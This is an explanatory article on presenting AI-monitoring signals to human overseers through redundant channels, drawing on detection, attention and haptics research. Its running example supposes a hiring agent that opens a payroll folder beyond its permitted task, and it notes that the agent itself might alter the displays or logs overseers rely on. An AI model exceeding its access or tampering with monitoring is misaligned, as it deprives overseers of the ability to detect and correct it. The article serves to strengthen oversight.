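# Redundant encoding of monitoring signals for human overseers of AI systems

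## What does it mean to report the same signal through several channels?

Redundant encoding means presenting the same information through two or more channels, so that a person can pick it up from any of them. For example, some smoke alarms flash as well as sound. Engineers use the technique in cockpits, vehicles and control rooms, where one person watches a machine that mostly runs itself. People now monitor AI systems in the same way. An overseer is a person who monitors an AI system and can question, correct or stop it. Overseers seldom watch the system's actions directly, so they depend on monitoring signals, which are displayed information about what the system is doing or what state it is in.

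Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to sort job applications. The agent may only read the applications and write a shortlist. A member of the personnel department oversees it. A text log on her screen records every action and marks it "inside" or "outside" the permitted task. When an action falls outside, a status chart next to the log turns from grey to red and her wristband vibrates. The log, chart and wristband are each a channel, a route by which the signal reaches her. The log and chart share a modality, sight, while the wristband uses touch.

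When the agent opens the payroll folder, does the overseer notice sooner, or more reliably, with three channels than with one? Can she still trust what she sees if someone, or the agent itself, has altered the displays? Most of the evidence on both questions comes from pilots, drone operators, control-room staff and laboratory volunteers. Studies of people checking AI agents are recent and mostly concern information shown on screens.

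### Why overseers depend on their displays

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes oversight as effective when people can detect wrong outputs and malfunctions and intervene appropriately. It adopts four conditions from earlier work. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct (for example, she is not exhausted) and the motivation to do the job properly. Displays mainly help with the knowledge condition, which the literature calls epistemic access. In the paper's workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, a little under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. An overseer in that position needs something to direct her attention.

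*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. The article does not prescribe a number of channels or require two displays of the same fact to use separate measurements. It comes closest to requiring redundancy for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in certain police and border uses. This rule duplicates the human judgement, but both people may still be looking at the same output.

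These duties do not apply yet. Under the July 2026 amendment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Annex III includes recruitment, so it would cover the agent above.

### The path from event to judgement

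A monitoring signal passes through several stages before it can change what the overseer does, and it can fail at nearly all of them.

| Stage | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent opens the payroll folder | (This is the fact to report) |
| Sensor or log | Logging software records the access | The software misses it, or someone edits the record |
| Processing | A rule compares the access with a list of permitted folders | The list is out of date and includes payroll |
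| Display | The log, the chart and the wristband present the result | The screen freezes; the wristband's battery dies |
| Sense | The overseer's eyes or skin pick up the change | She is reading an application, or has left her desk |
| Judgement | She decides whether the agent has left its task | She takes the signal for one more false alarm |

Redundancy can enter this path early or late. In the example so far it enters late, because the monitoring software reaches one result, "outside", and then copies it to three displays. The copies protect against problems later in the path. If the battery dies, the chart still turns red, and if the overseer is away from her screen, the wristband still vibrates. A second channel may also help her notice a signal that she could have caught from the first one alone, though psychologists dispute why.

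Copying a signal to several channels doesn't protect against faults that occur before the copying. If the logging software misses the payroll access, the log has no line for it, the chart stays grey and the wristband stays still. Together, the three displays give the overseer no more evidence than any one of them, because all three would look the same whether the agent had behaved or the software had failed. This is a common-source failure, in which one fault or act of tampering makes several channels wrong in the same way.

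To guard against it, redundancy has to enter at the start of the path, with a second measurement of the event itself. The company's file server, for instance, may keep its own record of who opened which folder, and the agent's logging software plays no part in writing it. A display that draws on the server's record is an independent source. It gives the overseer something that three copies cannot, a cross-check: she can compare two reports of the same fact and see whether they agree. If the log shows nothing and the server shows an access to payroll, at least one of them is wrong. (The comparison alone does not settle which.)

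Whether channels are independent depends on where their signals come from and how they reach the overseer, not on how they look. Two identical charts may rest on separate measurements, while a log, a chart and a vibration may all rest on one record. An overseer cannot tell by looking and would need to know how the system is wired. Channels can also be only partly independent. If the agent's log and the server's record sit on the same machine behind the same administrator's password, a single break-in reaches both. A second source also introduces a problem, since two records can disagree even if neither has been tampered with, because their clocks differ or because only one counts a file preview as an access.

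The two arrangements therefore need separate evidence. An experiment in which people respond faster to a light plus a buzz than to a light alone is evidence about how well people notice a signal. It doesn't show whether they would catch a falsified light, because in nearly every such experiment the light and the buzz come from the same trigger. Even an excellent independent record won't help people notice a problem if nobody opens the window that displays it.

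### Measuring whether the overseer does better

The two simplest measures are the hit rate, which is the share of real problems that the overseer reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal cases that she reports as problems. Neither is informative without the other, since an overseer who reports every case as a problem has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out for psychologists, separates two things that these rates mix together. The theory assumes that every case produces some strength of evidence in the observer's mind, and that she reports a problem when the strength passes a threshold, called the criterion. Problems tend to produce stronger evidence than normal cases, but the two ranges overlap, so no criterion catches every problem without also catching some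 normal cases. Sensitivity, written *d'* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average problem and the average normal case, in units of standard deviation:

*d'* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d'* of 0 means the person cannot tell problems from normal cases.

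Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The *z* values are 1.5 and −0.5, so *d'* is 2.00. If the agent in the running example takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them outside its task, an overseer with those rates catches about 9 of the 10 and raises about 305 false alarms. If she becomes stricter by one standard deviation while the displays stay the same, her hit rate falls to 0.69 and her false-alarm rate to 0.07, so she catches about 7 problems and raises about 66 false alarms. Her *d'* is still 2.00 because she tells good actions from bad as well as before and has only become less ready to say "problem".

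Adding a vibrating wristband to a visual display might make an overseer readier to report a signal without making her better at telling signals from noise. Her hit rate would rise, and a study that published only hit rates would make the wristband look like a success. A falling hit rate can also be misread. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that the cause is usually a change in response bias (the readiness to report a signal), not a loss of sensitivity. A manager who saw only the falling hit rate might buy clearer displays, which would not address the usual cause.

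*d'* is free of response bias only if the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of case, and researchers can't check this from yes-or-no answers alone. The equal spread is the more doubtful assumption. Because *z*(1) is infinite, the formula also fails when someone catches every problem, which happens easily in monitoring studies with only a few problems per session. Researchers then adjust the rates slightly or use other measures, such as *A'*, which typically runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance.

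Researchers also measure response time, workload and situation awareness, which detection scores leave out. Response time is the delay before the person reacts. It is usually measured only for the problems the person caught, so a display can score well on it even if people miss more problems. Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. People most often rate it themselves on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with scales for time pressure, effort and frustration, among others. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, and researchers often test it by pausing a simulation and asking questions. A display can improve one of these measures without improving the others. The wristband may well shorten the overseer's response time and add nothing to her understanding, since a vibration does not identify the folder.

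### What a fair test requires

The relevant measure is the redundancy gain, the improvement with redundant channels over the best single channel. It can be negative if the extra channel distracts the overseer. Measuring it properly is harder than it sounds, and much of the applied research has not done so.

To begin with, every channel must carry the same content. If the text log names the payroll folder and the wristband merely vibrates, then people who have both will beat people who have only the wristband, and the reason may be the folder's name. A review for NASA by Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper, in *Advanced Multimodal Solutions for Information Presentation*, keeps the two cases apart. Redundancy there means the same information in more than one sensory channel, and complementarity means related information that the person has to merge. (Their definition counts only different senses, so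 a log plus a chart would fall outside it, but the reasoning carries over.)

The signals must also be equally easy to detect. If a faint chart is paired with a strong vibration, performance will improve, but perhaps only because the vibration is strong. Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper found that applied studies rarely establish this equivalence beforehand. Pitts and Sarter (2015) report in *Crossmodal matching* that more than 95% of studies of multimodal information processing skip the step in which participants adjust a light, a sound and a vibration until they seem equally intense. Even this step doesn't guarantee equivalence. When Pitts and Sarter had 18 people make such matches using three techniques, the consistency of each person's matches depended on the technique and on the order of the stimuli. Two signals that seem equally intense in a quiet laboratory also may not be equally noticeable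 to someone busy reading.

Three channels can make seven displays: three single ones, three pairs and one with all three. Few experimenters test all seven, which is understandable given the effort, but the missing baselines limit what anyone can conclude. Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper describe a simulated combat-vehicle study in which warnings by sight, sound and touch together beat warnings by two senses, although the experimenters had not tried every pair. Glumm, Kehring and White compared a visual cue alone with four paired cues for locating targets. Reaction times to the cues differed, but task performance and workload did not differ significantly. Because the study did not test touch or sound alone, a faster reaction to sight plus touch could be due to touch by itself. Helleberg and Wickens (2003), in *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance*, used a fuller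 design, giving 15 flight instructors air-traffic instructions by sound, by sight and by both.

Even with every baseline in place, researchers can compare against the wrong one. For example, one overseer might catch 90% of problems with the chart and 60% with the wristband, while another does the reverse. Each channel then averages 75%. If both overseers get both channels and each uses the one that suits her, the average rises to 90%. That is 15 points above the average for either channel alone, but neither overseer has done better than she did with her own best channel.

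Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, showed how often comparing group averages wrongly suggests that people combine two cues. They simulated 18 observers who did not combine the cues but followed only the one that was better for them, which was cue 1 for five observers and cue 2 for thirteen. Performance with both cues was significantly better than the group average for either cue (p = 0.002 and 0.003), but not significantly better than performance with each observer's own better cue (p = 0.388). Under some conditions, the group comparison produced false positives in up to 100% of simulated experiments, while the individual comparison kept them below the usual 5%. Of the 45 published studies they screened, 80% had used the group comparison. Those studies concern fine perceptual judgements, such as the size or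 position of an object, and not the monitoring of machines, but the same averaging problem applies to hit rates and response times.

The group comparison still has some use for a designer, though. A company that must give all its overseers the same display, without knowing who does better with which channel, would actually gain the 15 points in the example above. It might gain them more cheaply by letting each person choose a channel.

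## Why might a second channel help a person notice a problem?

People usually respond faster to two signals than to one. The simplest explanation is that they react to whichever signal they notice first. Suppose the overseer of the job-application agent takes either 1 second or 3 seconds, equally often, to react when the chart turns red, and the same is true of her wristband. With either channel alone, she averages 2 seconds. With both, if the two delays are unrelated, she takes 3 seconds only when she is slow to notice both signals. That happens a quarter of the time, so her average falls to 1.5 seconds, even though neither signal makes the other easier to notice. Psychologists call this explanation a race model and the gain statistical facilitation.

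The gain depends on whether the channels are slow on the same occasions. If they are always slow together, perhaps because she is absorbed in an application, she still averages 2 seconds and the wristband adds nothing. If one is always fast when the other is slow, she reacts within 1 second every time.

### Testing for more than a race

No race can do better than that last case, and in 1982 the psychologist Miller turned this limit into a test. Gondan and Minakata (2015), in *A tutorial on testing the race model inequality*, derive it in a few steps. In a race, a person has responded to the pair by time *t* if she has responded by then to signal A or to signal B. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. For every *t*, then:

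P(RT ≤ *t* | both) ≤ P(RT ≤ *t* | A) + P(RT ≤ *t* | B)

RT is the response time, and the vertical line means "given". If people respond to 10% of tones and 5% of lights within 200 milliseconds, a race cannot produce more than 15% when tone and light come together, so 20% would violate the inequality. Only the fastest responses can violate it, because at later times the right-hand side is greater than 1, the maximum for any probability.

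Researchers usually take a violation to mean that the signals are combined before the response, which they call coactivation. In one version of this explanation, activation from both signals adds up until it reaches the level that triggers a reaction. A colour change and a vibration that were each too faint to make the overseer react might then do so together, so the wristband would give her more than a second chance to notice the problem.

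The inequality assumes that each signal takes as long to process when paired as when presented alone (context invariance), though it doesn't assume that the channels are independent. If context invariance fails, the data can violate the inequality even when the person doesn't combine the signals. Gondan and Minakata give the example of a participant who closes her eyes during a block of trials in which every target includes a sound. Mixing the trials at random prevents this, but people then respond more slowly to a tone when the previous trial was a light than when it was another tone. This delay affects only the single signals, so it makes the pair look better than it is. Data that satisfy the inequality also don't prove that the person simply responded to whichever signal was processed first.

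The results of Miller's own experiment, which used a tone and an asterisk, violated the inequality. In *Evaluation of Cognitive Processing in Redundant Audio-Visual Signals*, Fox, Glavan and Houpt (2014) repeated it with 119 students and analysed the 92 who were at least 90% accurate. The students clicked a mouse when they noticed the tone, the asterisk or both, and otherwise did nothing. They took 492 milliseconds on average for the tone, 353 for the asterisk and 330 for the pair. The 23-millisecond gain over the asterisk alone was real but small, and the group as a whole showed no clear violation. Five of the 92 did significantly better than an independent race would predict, and 12 did significantly worse. In a second sample of 12 paid participants, three did better and one did worse. Whether a group violates the inequality may therefore depend a good deal on who is in it.

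The benefit of a second channel may also depend on the signals. In *The variability of multisensory processes of natural stimuli*, people and rhesus monkeys had to detect a large set of natural sights and sounds. Some pairs produced strong gains, while others produced clearly slower responses than the faster signal alone. Researchers seldom see such losses because they usually pool the data from all stimuli. Even a clear violation is open to dispute. The usual explanation is that the senses pool their signals, but *Multisensory stimuli shift perceptual priors to facilitate rapid behavior* offers changed expectations as an alternative.

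For an overseer, the dispute probably matters less than the size of the effect. In *Visuo-tactile interactions in the congenitally deaf*, deaf participants responded 37 milliseconds faster to sight and touch together than to touch alone, which was the faster of the two single signals. If the agent has just opened the payroll folder, a gain of that size won't change what the overseer can do about it. A second channel would be far more useful if it kept her from missing the signal. These experiments provide little evidence about that, because the participants are waiting for signals and miss very few.

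### The chance of missing both signals

A second channel can give a person another chance to notice a problem. Suppose she notices a signal on one channel with probability 0.7 and on the other with probability 0.6. If the two are independent, she misses both with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so she notices at least one with probability 0.88.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Gondan and Minakata call it "poorly motivated" and advise against using the equivalent equation for response times. The error rates that Fox and colleagues report also give some reason for doubt. Their 92 students missed 3.45% of tones and 2.96% of asterisks. If those misses had been independent, the students would have missed about 0.1% of the pairs, but they missed 1.98%. Averaging over people who differ in reliability may explain part of the gap. Lapses of attention probably explain another part, because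 someone whose mind has wandered misses the next signal whether it is a sound or an image.

The direction of the overseer's gaze creates a similar dependence. Suppose, again for illustration, that she looks at the screen 60% of the time, each signal is brief, and she notices any one visual signal with probability 0.9 when she is looking. She notices a vibration with probability 0.8 wherever she is looking.

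| Channels | Calculation | Probability of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| One visual signal | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Two visual signals | 0.6 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) | 0.594 |
| Vibration alone | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| One visual signal and vibration | 1 − (0.46 × 0.2) | 0.908 |

The second visual signal adds only about five percentage points because it can't help during the 40% of the time when she is looking elsewhere. Treating the two visual signals as independent would wrongly give a probability of 0.79. Adding the vibration instead raises the probability by 37 points, but most of that increase would come from using the vibration alone. Compared with the best single channel, redundancy adds 0.908 − 0.80, or about 11 points.

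Even this gain depends on when the overseer misses the vibration. Suppose she feels every vibration at her desk but only half of them when she is walking about, away from the screen, and still notices 80% overall. Adding the visual signal leaves the total at 80%, because she misses vibrations only when she can't see the screen. A designer therefore needs to know whether the second channel works when the first does not, as well as how reliable each is on average.

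Some laboratory evidence supports this reasoning. *Impact of the spatial congruence of redundant targets* compared pairs of signals within one sense with pairs that combined sight and touch. Pairs within one sense produced a larger gain when the signals appeared on opposite sides than on the same side, but position made no difference for sight plus touch. The paper concludes that more independent estimates of the same event produce larger gains.

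### False alarms and combined evidence

A second channel can also increase the number of false alarms. If each of two channels gives a false alarm in 5% of normal cases and they err independently, a person who responds to either one will respond in 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75% of normal cases. If 990 of an agent's 1,000 actions are normal, the person will respond to about 97 false alarms, compared with about 50 when using one channel.

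Part of the rise in hit rate from 0.7 to 0.88 in the earlier example may therefore come only from the overseer being readier to report problems. Suppose she has just the better channel, with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, if she relaxed her criterion until her false-alarm rate also reached 9.75%, she would catch about 81% of problems. The second channel would then account for about 7 of the 18 percentage points gained, since relaxing her criterion alone would provide the other 11.

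A second channel adds false alarms only when it can err separately from the first. If the monitoring software wrongly marks an action as "outside", the chart turns red and the wristband vibrates because of the same mistake, so the wristband adds no new false alarm. An independent source, such as the file server's record, can add false alarms through its own errors. The wristband can also add them if the overseer sometimes mistakes her phone's vibration for the wristband's.

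Responding to either signal is also a fairly crude way to use two channels. A person could instead weigh the evidence from both before deciding, so that two doubtful signs count for more than one. If she does this ideally and the noise in each channel is independent, her sensitivity is

*d'* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are her sensitivities with each channel alone. For two equally good channels, adding the evidence doubles the distance between problems and normal cases, while the spread of the noise grows only by a factor of √2 because independent errors partly cancel. Two channels with a *d'* of 2 therefore give 2.83. Stanislaw and Todorov's observer, whose *d'* was 2, caught about 9 problems in 10 and would have raised about 305 false alarms over the agent's 1,000 actions. With a second, independent channel of the same quality, she could catch as many problems with about 91.

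If the channels' errors are correlated, they cancel less and the gain shrinks. For two equally good channels with correlation ρ (0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when they are identical), the combined sensitivity is *d'* × √(2 / (1 + ρ)). At a correlation of 0.5, the overseer would raise about 207 false alarms for the same number of catches. At 1, she would be back to 305, because the second channel would only repeat the first.

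The log, chart and wristband in the running example all draw on the same record, so combining them can reduce only the noise in the overseer's own senses. It is also uncertain how closely people match the ideal formula, because most of the published studies that Scheller and Nardini screened used a comparison that can suggest people are combining signals when they are not.

### Whether the signals compete for attention

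The calculations so far assume that a signal is as noticeable alongside other signals as it is alone. Psychologists disagree about whether this is true for someone who is already busy.

On the older view, which Kahneman set out in 1973, a person has a single pool of mental effort, and every task draws on it. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, argues for several pools instead. In his multiple resource theory, tasks interfere less if they differ along four dimensions:

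- stage: perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out an action
- code: spatial or verbal
- modality: sight or hearing
- visual channel: focal vision, which people use for reading and recognising things, or ambient vision, which covers the whole field and registers orientation and movement

Wickens turns this into a simple score. Each of two tasks gets 0 to 2 points for difficulty, and the pair gets one more point for every dimension on which they overlap, so the total runs from 0 to 8. Suppose an overseer is reading applications (difficult, 2 points) while watching for warnings (easy, 1 point). If a warning is a line of text in the log, the tasks overlap on all four dimensions and the total is 7. If the warning is spoken, they overlap only on the stage and the verbal code, and the total is 5. If it is a plain tone, they overlap only on the stage, and the total is 4. By this score,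 adding a sound is better than adding more text. The model offers no such support for the wristband because it does not include touch, which Wickens lists among the additions still to be made.

Wickens reports that in a driving simulator, a version of this model accounted for 98% of the variance in how drivers responded to unexpected hazards and 92% of the variance in a second task inside the car. It predicted lane keeping poorly, which drivers protected at the expense of other tasks. The model had only nine conditions to fit, which makes those figures less impressive. Wickens also says the theory matters mainly when several tasks together exceed what a person can handle, so an overseer with attention to spare may notice a text warning about as well as a tone. Separate pools don't rule out interference, because tasks in different senses still share some perceptual resources and a sound can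 pull attention away from more important work. *Redundant-target processing is robust against changes to task load* (Morey, Thomas and McCarley, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which presenting a target by sight and sound together disrupted a tracking task.

Limited-capacity accounts hold that the two signals draw on the same limited supply of attention. Each signal then takes longer to process when the other is present, and the gain from a second channel is smaller than in an independent race. At the extreme, any attention given to one channel is taken from the other, and the person does no better than if she attended to them one after the other. On this view, a busy overseer whose log, chart and wristband all change at once gets less from each than if it had changed alone. She might get even less as her other work becomes more demanding.

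Morey and colleagues tested both possibilities with 120 students. Letters appeared in the two upper corners of a screen, and the students pressed a button if at least one was a T and did nothing if both were Ls. Some only watched for the letters, while others also used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving marker. Without the tracking task, students responded 37 milliseconds faster to two Ts than to one T in the corner where they were faster. An independent race predicts a larger gain, so the two signals appeared to compete. The measured gain may even have been inflated, because the L shown with a lone T could have slowed the response to it. Tracking slowed responses to one T by 55 milliseconds, but the gain from a second T was almost unchanged, at 36 milliseconds. In a repetition where every student did both versions, the gains were 37 and 31 milliseconds and did not differ reliably.

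These results are consistent with limited capacity within vision, but not with the further prediction that extra work makes a redundant signal less useful. The participants also expected a letter every few seconds and missed only about 1% of the targets. An overseer may wait hours for a signal, and the experiment does not show how much a second signal would help after such a wait.

The evidence on sight and touch is mixed. Murphy and Dalton (2016), in *Out of Touch?*, had 16 people look for an X or an N in a ring of letters and then report whether they had felt a brief vibration in either hand. When the other letters were all small o's, the search was easy and average sensitivity to the vibration (*d'*) was 2.84. When the other letters were varied capitals, *d'* fell to 1.99. Hits fell only from 91% to 88%, but false alarms rose from 14% to 31%. People who ignored the letters detected the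 vibration almost perfectly, so it was strong enough to feel. The 0.8 assumed above for the wristband may therefore be too high for someone absorbed in reading. However, vibrations came on half of the trials, and participants had to answer every time. Murphy and Dalton note that real warnings are rarer and that false alarms may be too.

The review *Can Limitations of Visuospatial Attention Be Circumvented?* lists eleven studies that support separate attentional resources for each sense and six that support shared ones. The kind of task may account for much of this disagreement. *Attentional Resource Allocation in Visuotactile Processing Depends on the Task* found that vision and touch shared only some attentional resources when people searched a display while locating touches on the body. The same researchers had earlier found complete overlap when both tasks were purely about location. So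 a wristband that buzzes on one side to point to a window might interfere more with tracking positions on a map than with reading.

Researchers also disagree about whether a busy person can still combine two signals. *Audition and vision share spatial attentional resources* reports that attentional load does not disrupt how people combine sight and sound, even though the two senses compete for spatial attention. But in *Visual Distractors Disrupt Audiovisual Integration Regardless of Stimulus Complexity*, Gibney, Aligbe and colleagues (2017) found that on-screen distractors did disrupt how people combined the two while responding quickly to sights and sounds.

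A second signal seems to help even when a person is attending to the wrong place. In *Visuospatial attention and redundancy gain* (2009), an arrow showed participants where a signal would probably appear. They responded more slowly when it appeared somewhere else, but having two signals helped them equally in both places. *Effects of spatial and selective attention on basic multisensory integration* compared signals that always appeared in the centre with signals that could appear in any of three places. The responses fitted a model in which evidence from sight and sound adds up, and attention changed how much evidence people required before responding. In both studies, participants were facing the display and waiting for something to happen, so the results don't carry over to an overseer who has turned away from the screen and can't see either of two visual signals.

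The largest gains came when people had to look directly at each item. In their last experiment, Morey and colleagues shrank the letters and surrounded them with others, so that students could not identify them with peripheral vision. A second T then saved 87 milliseconds without tracking and 121 with it. Pooling of signals isn't needed to explain this, because a student looking for a single T might check the wrong corner first, but when there were two, the first corner she checked always held one. Morey and colleagues suggest that designers keep the most conspicuous displays for critical signals and repeat less urgent ones in a quieter form. On this evidence, an overseer who has to inspect many small gauges one at a time would gain more from a repeated warning than one who can see her whole display at a glance.

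## Does adding touch to a visual display improve monitoring?

In most experiments, people notice more and react sooner when a vibration accompanies a visual display than when they have the display alone. There is much less evidence that the combination works better than the vibration alone, which would show a redundancy gain. Several experimenters never tested the vibration by itself.

### Changes that nobody commanded

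Cockpit automation can switch modes without an instruction from the pilot, for example in response to a sensor. Pilots often miss these changes, partly because they appear on displays that pilots have to look at directly. Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested whether a vibration on the wrist would help. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes the experiment, in which 21 flight instructors flew a simulator. A third of them received only visual cues about mode changes, a third received only vibrations, and a third received both.

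Instructors with only the visual display noticed 83% of the changes, while the two groups with vibration noticed nearly all of them. In one case, instructors with vibration responded in about 2 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for the visual group. For most other events, they were about 1 second faster. Sarter reports in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that the advantage was especially clear when the instructors were busy managing the automation. The vibrations did not make them fly less accurately or miss other events, such as nearby traffic.

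This is good evidence that touch helped, but we can learn little from it about redundancy. Instructors who had only the vibration already noticed almost every change, so adding the visual cue could hardly improve their detection. Each group also had only seven people, so a small difference between the two vibration groups would be hard to detect.

The visual cue was also weak. In a companion experiment, Sarter and a colleague gave instructors visual cues that they could see in their peripheral vision, either a more conspicuous version of the usual indicator or a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. These cues also improved detection, although the instructors still missed many changes. A better screen may therefore provide some of the benefit of a wristband. However, in a follow-up study, people detected such cues less well against a moving background of similar colours, which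 is common on modern flight decks.

### Where the gain is largest

In a meta-analysis of studies that compared visual feedback with visual-tactile feedback, the average gain from adding touch was 0.38 standard deviations (*g*; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). The gain was 0.63 for reaction time, 0.84 when workload was high and 0.77 when people had several tasks. *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) cites a related analysis of 43 studies, which also found that touch added most when people had several tasks and a high workload, whereas sound added most when they had one task and a moderate workload. Multiple resource theory would predict this pattern if it were extended to touch.

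However, the 0.38 figure comes from a comparison with vision alone, so it is not a redundancy gain. The meta-analysis also cites work on vibrating computer mice and scroll bars, so its average may not be a good guide to monitoring.

In *Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks*, Cun, Fan and colleagues (2025) found the largest benefit when people had little to do. They had 22 people work through the routine steps of a simulated take-off. In each trial, an alarm signalled one of four problems, such as an engine failure, and the participant had 8 seconds to press the matching key. The alarm could be a flashing message, a spoken warning, or one of four combinations of sight, sound and a vibration on the wrist. It could come during a quiet spell, during a judgement about airspeed, just after that judgement, or just after a simple spoken callout,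 which the experimenters classed as low workload.

After the simple callout, 16 of the 22 participants missed the flashing message when it appeared alone, but none missed it when their wrist also vibrated. At the other three moments, participants responded correctly to the flashing message alone 62 out of 66 times, so adding vibration could not improve the results much.

Cun and colleagues suggest that participants relaxed once they had made the callout. This may be right, and it would matter for an overseer who spends most of the day waiting. But each participant met each combination of alarm and workload only once, and the low-workload alarm always came at the same point in the take-off, so the misses may have had as much to do with where people were looking as with how relaxed they were. Either explanation is compatible with the meta-analysis, since a vibration should help most when a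 person's eyes or attention are away from the display, whether she is busy or has stopped watching.

This experiment did not include a vibration-only alarm, on the grounds that a vibration conveys too little detail. Participants learned from a buzz on the wrist that there was an alarm, then read the message to find out which alarm it was and which of the four keys to press. The vibration and the message were therefore complementary rather than redundant.

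### Comparing both channels with touch alone

A study at Cranfield University comes closer to a test of redundancy because one of its conditions used touch alone. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 students and research staff monitor a simulated self-driving car and drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in from random directions, starting from any of 8 positions on one level around the car or 14 positions at three altitudes around the drone.

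Participants watched four camera views on three large monitors, wore a vest with 40 small vibrating motors while the monitors were off, or used the monitors and vest together. For the car, a one-second vibration on the back showed the direction of each approaching vehicle. For the drone, the front of the vest also vibrated, at the upper chest for vehicles above and at the abdomen for vehicles below.

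Each participant completed three trials with every display in each setting. They pressed a key when they felt ready, described the number, positions and order of the approaching vehicles, and then rated their situation awareness and workload. The awareness questionnaire, SART, has three components. Demand is how unstable, complex and changeable the situation seems. Supply is how much attention the person has available for it. Understanding depends on the quantity and quality of the information and on how familiar the situation is. The overall score is supply plus understanding minus demand.

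| Setting | Display | Overall awareness | Demand | Supply | Understanding | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Screens only | 21.28 | 3.90 | 4.50 | 4.99 | 4.74 |
| Car | Vest only | 23.69 | 3.46 | 4.56 | 5.27 | 4.64 |
| Car | Both | 25.45 | 3.70 | 4.72 | 5.88 | 4.81 |
| Drone | Screens only | 15.98 | 5.76 | 5.09 | 4.30 | 5.44 |
| Drone | Vest only | 21.52 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 4.95 | 5.53 |
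| Drone | Both | 21.52 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.09 | 5.79 |

(The running text of the paper gives 23.69 for both channels in the car setting. The table's 25.45 is the figure that fits the component scores.)

Across the two settings combined, participants rated their awareness higher with the vest alone (p = 0.007) and with the vest and screens together (p = 0.004) than with the screens alone. Both differences were fairly large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. Ratings with the vest and screens together were not reliably higher than with the vest alone (p = 0.441), so the study found no redundancy gain in overall awareness.

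Participants did show better understanding with both channels than with the vest alone, by a small to medium margin (*g* = 0.37, p = 0.039). Wang and colleagues suggest that participants could check what they felt against what they saw. However, the result compares group averages, so it can't rule out the problem Scheller and Nardini describe, in which each person just follows whichever channel works better for them.

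The vest's advantage in overall awareness is also harder to interpret than it looks. In the drone setting, the vest alone scored 5.5 points higher than the screens alone, and about 3.3 of those points came from lower ratings of demand. In the car setting, lower demand accounted for about 1.3 of 2.4 points. Someone whose monitors are off may well find a situation less complex because she sees less of it. SART counts this as better awareness, although she may know less. (The differences in demand were not significant when tested separately, so this explanation is tentative.)

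Ratings do not measure whether participants were right about where the vehicles were. Wang and colleagues collected spoken reports that could have shown this, but they do not say how accurate those reports were. They also cite an earlier comparison in which SART scores were related more to people's confidence and their own view of their performance than to what they knew. A vest that gives a clear direction could make people confident even if they misinterpret its signals. Participants practised with the vest until they said they could tell the vibrations apart, but nobody tested them against a fixed standard of accuracy.

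The two channels also carried slightly different information. The vest vibrated only for vehicles that were closing in, whereas people using the screens had to pick those vehicles out of the traffic. A fairer visual display would have highlighted them. Every trial included a tone when the danger began, and participants had unlimited time to respond. The experiment therefore tested how well people felt they could locate hazards after an alert, not whether a vibration would make them notice something they would otherwise miss.

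The order of the trials is a smaller concern. Each of the three displays came first for a third of the participants, which spreads the effects of practice and tiredness across the displays. Scheduling determined the order of the car and drone settings, so practice could have distorted the comparison between them, but it is less likely to explain the differences between displays.

The paper concludes that the vest improved awareness without increasing workload. Ratings of workload did not differ significantly between displays (p = 0.460), but the study had little power to detect a modest difference. In both settings, the average rating was highest when both channels were used, so a small increase in workload is still possible.

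### Touch compared with sound

A designer can often supplement a visual display with touch, sound or both. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi-sensory cues*, Hancock, Mercado and colleagues (2013) compared these options with 60 cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets watched three screens for messages from a particular sender, a particular route marker along a road, and new symbols on a map. In three of the four sessions, a cue accompanied every target and indicated which screen it was on. The cue was a vibration (on the left, front or right of the waist), a tone from a speaker under the screen, or both.

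| Cue | Response time (seconds) | Misses | False alarms | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 35.63 |
| Vibration | 1.94 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 24.62 |
| Tone | 2.12 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 23.09 |
| Both | 1.93 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 21.34 |

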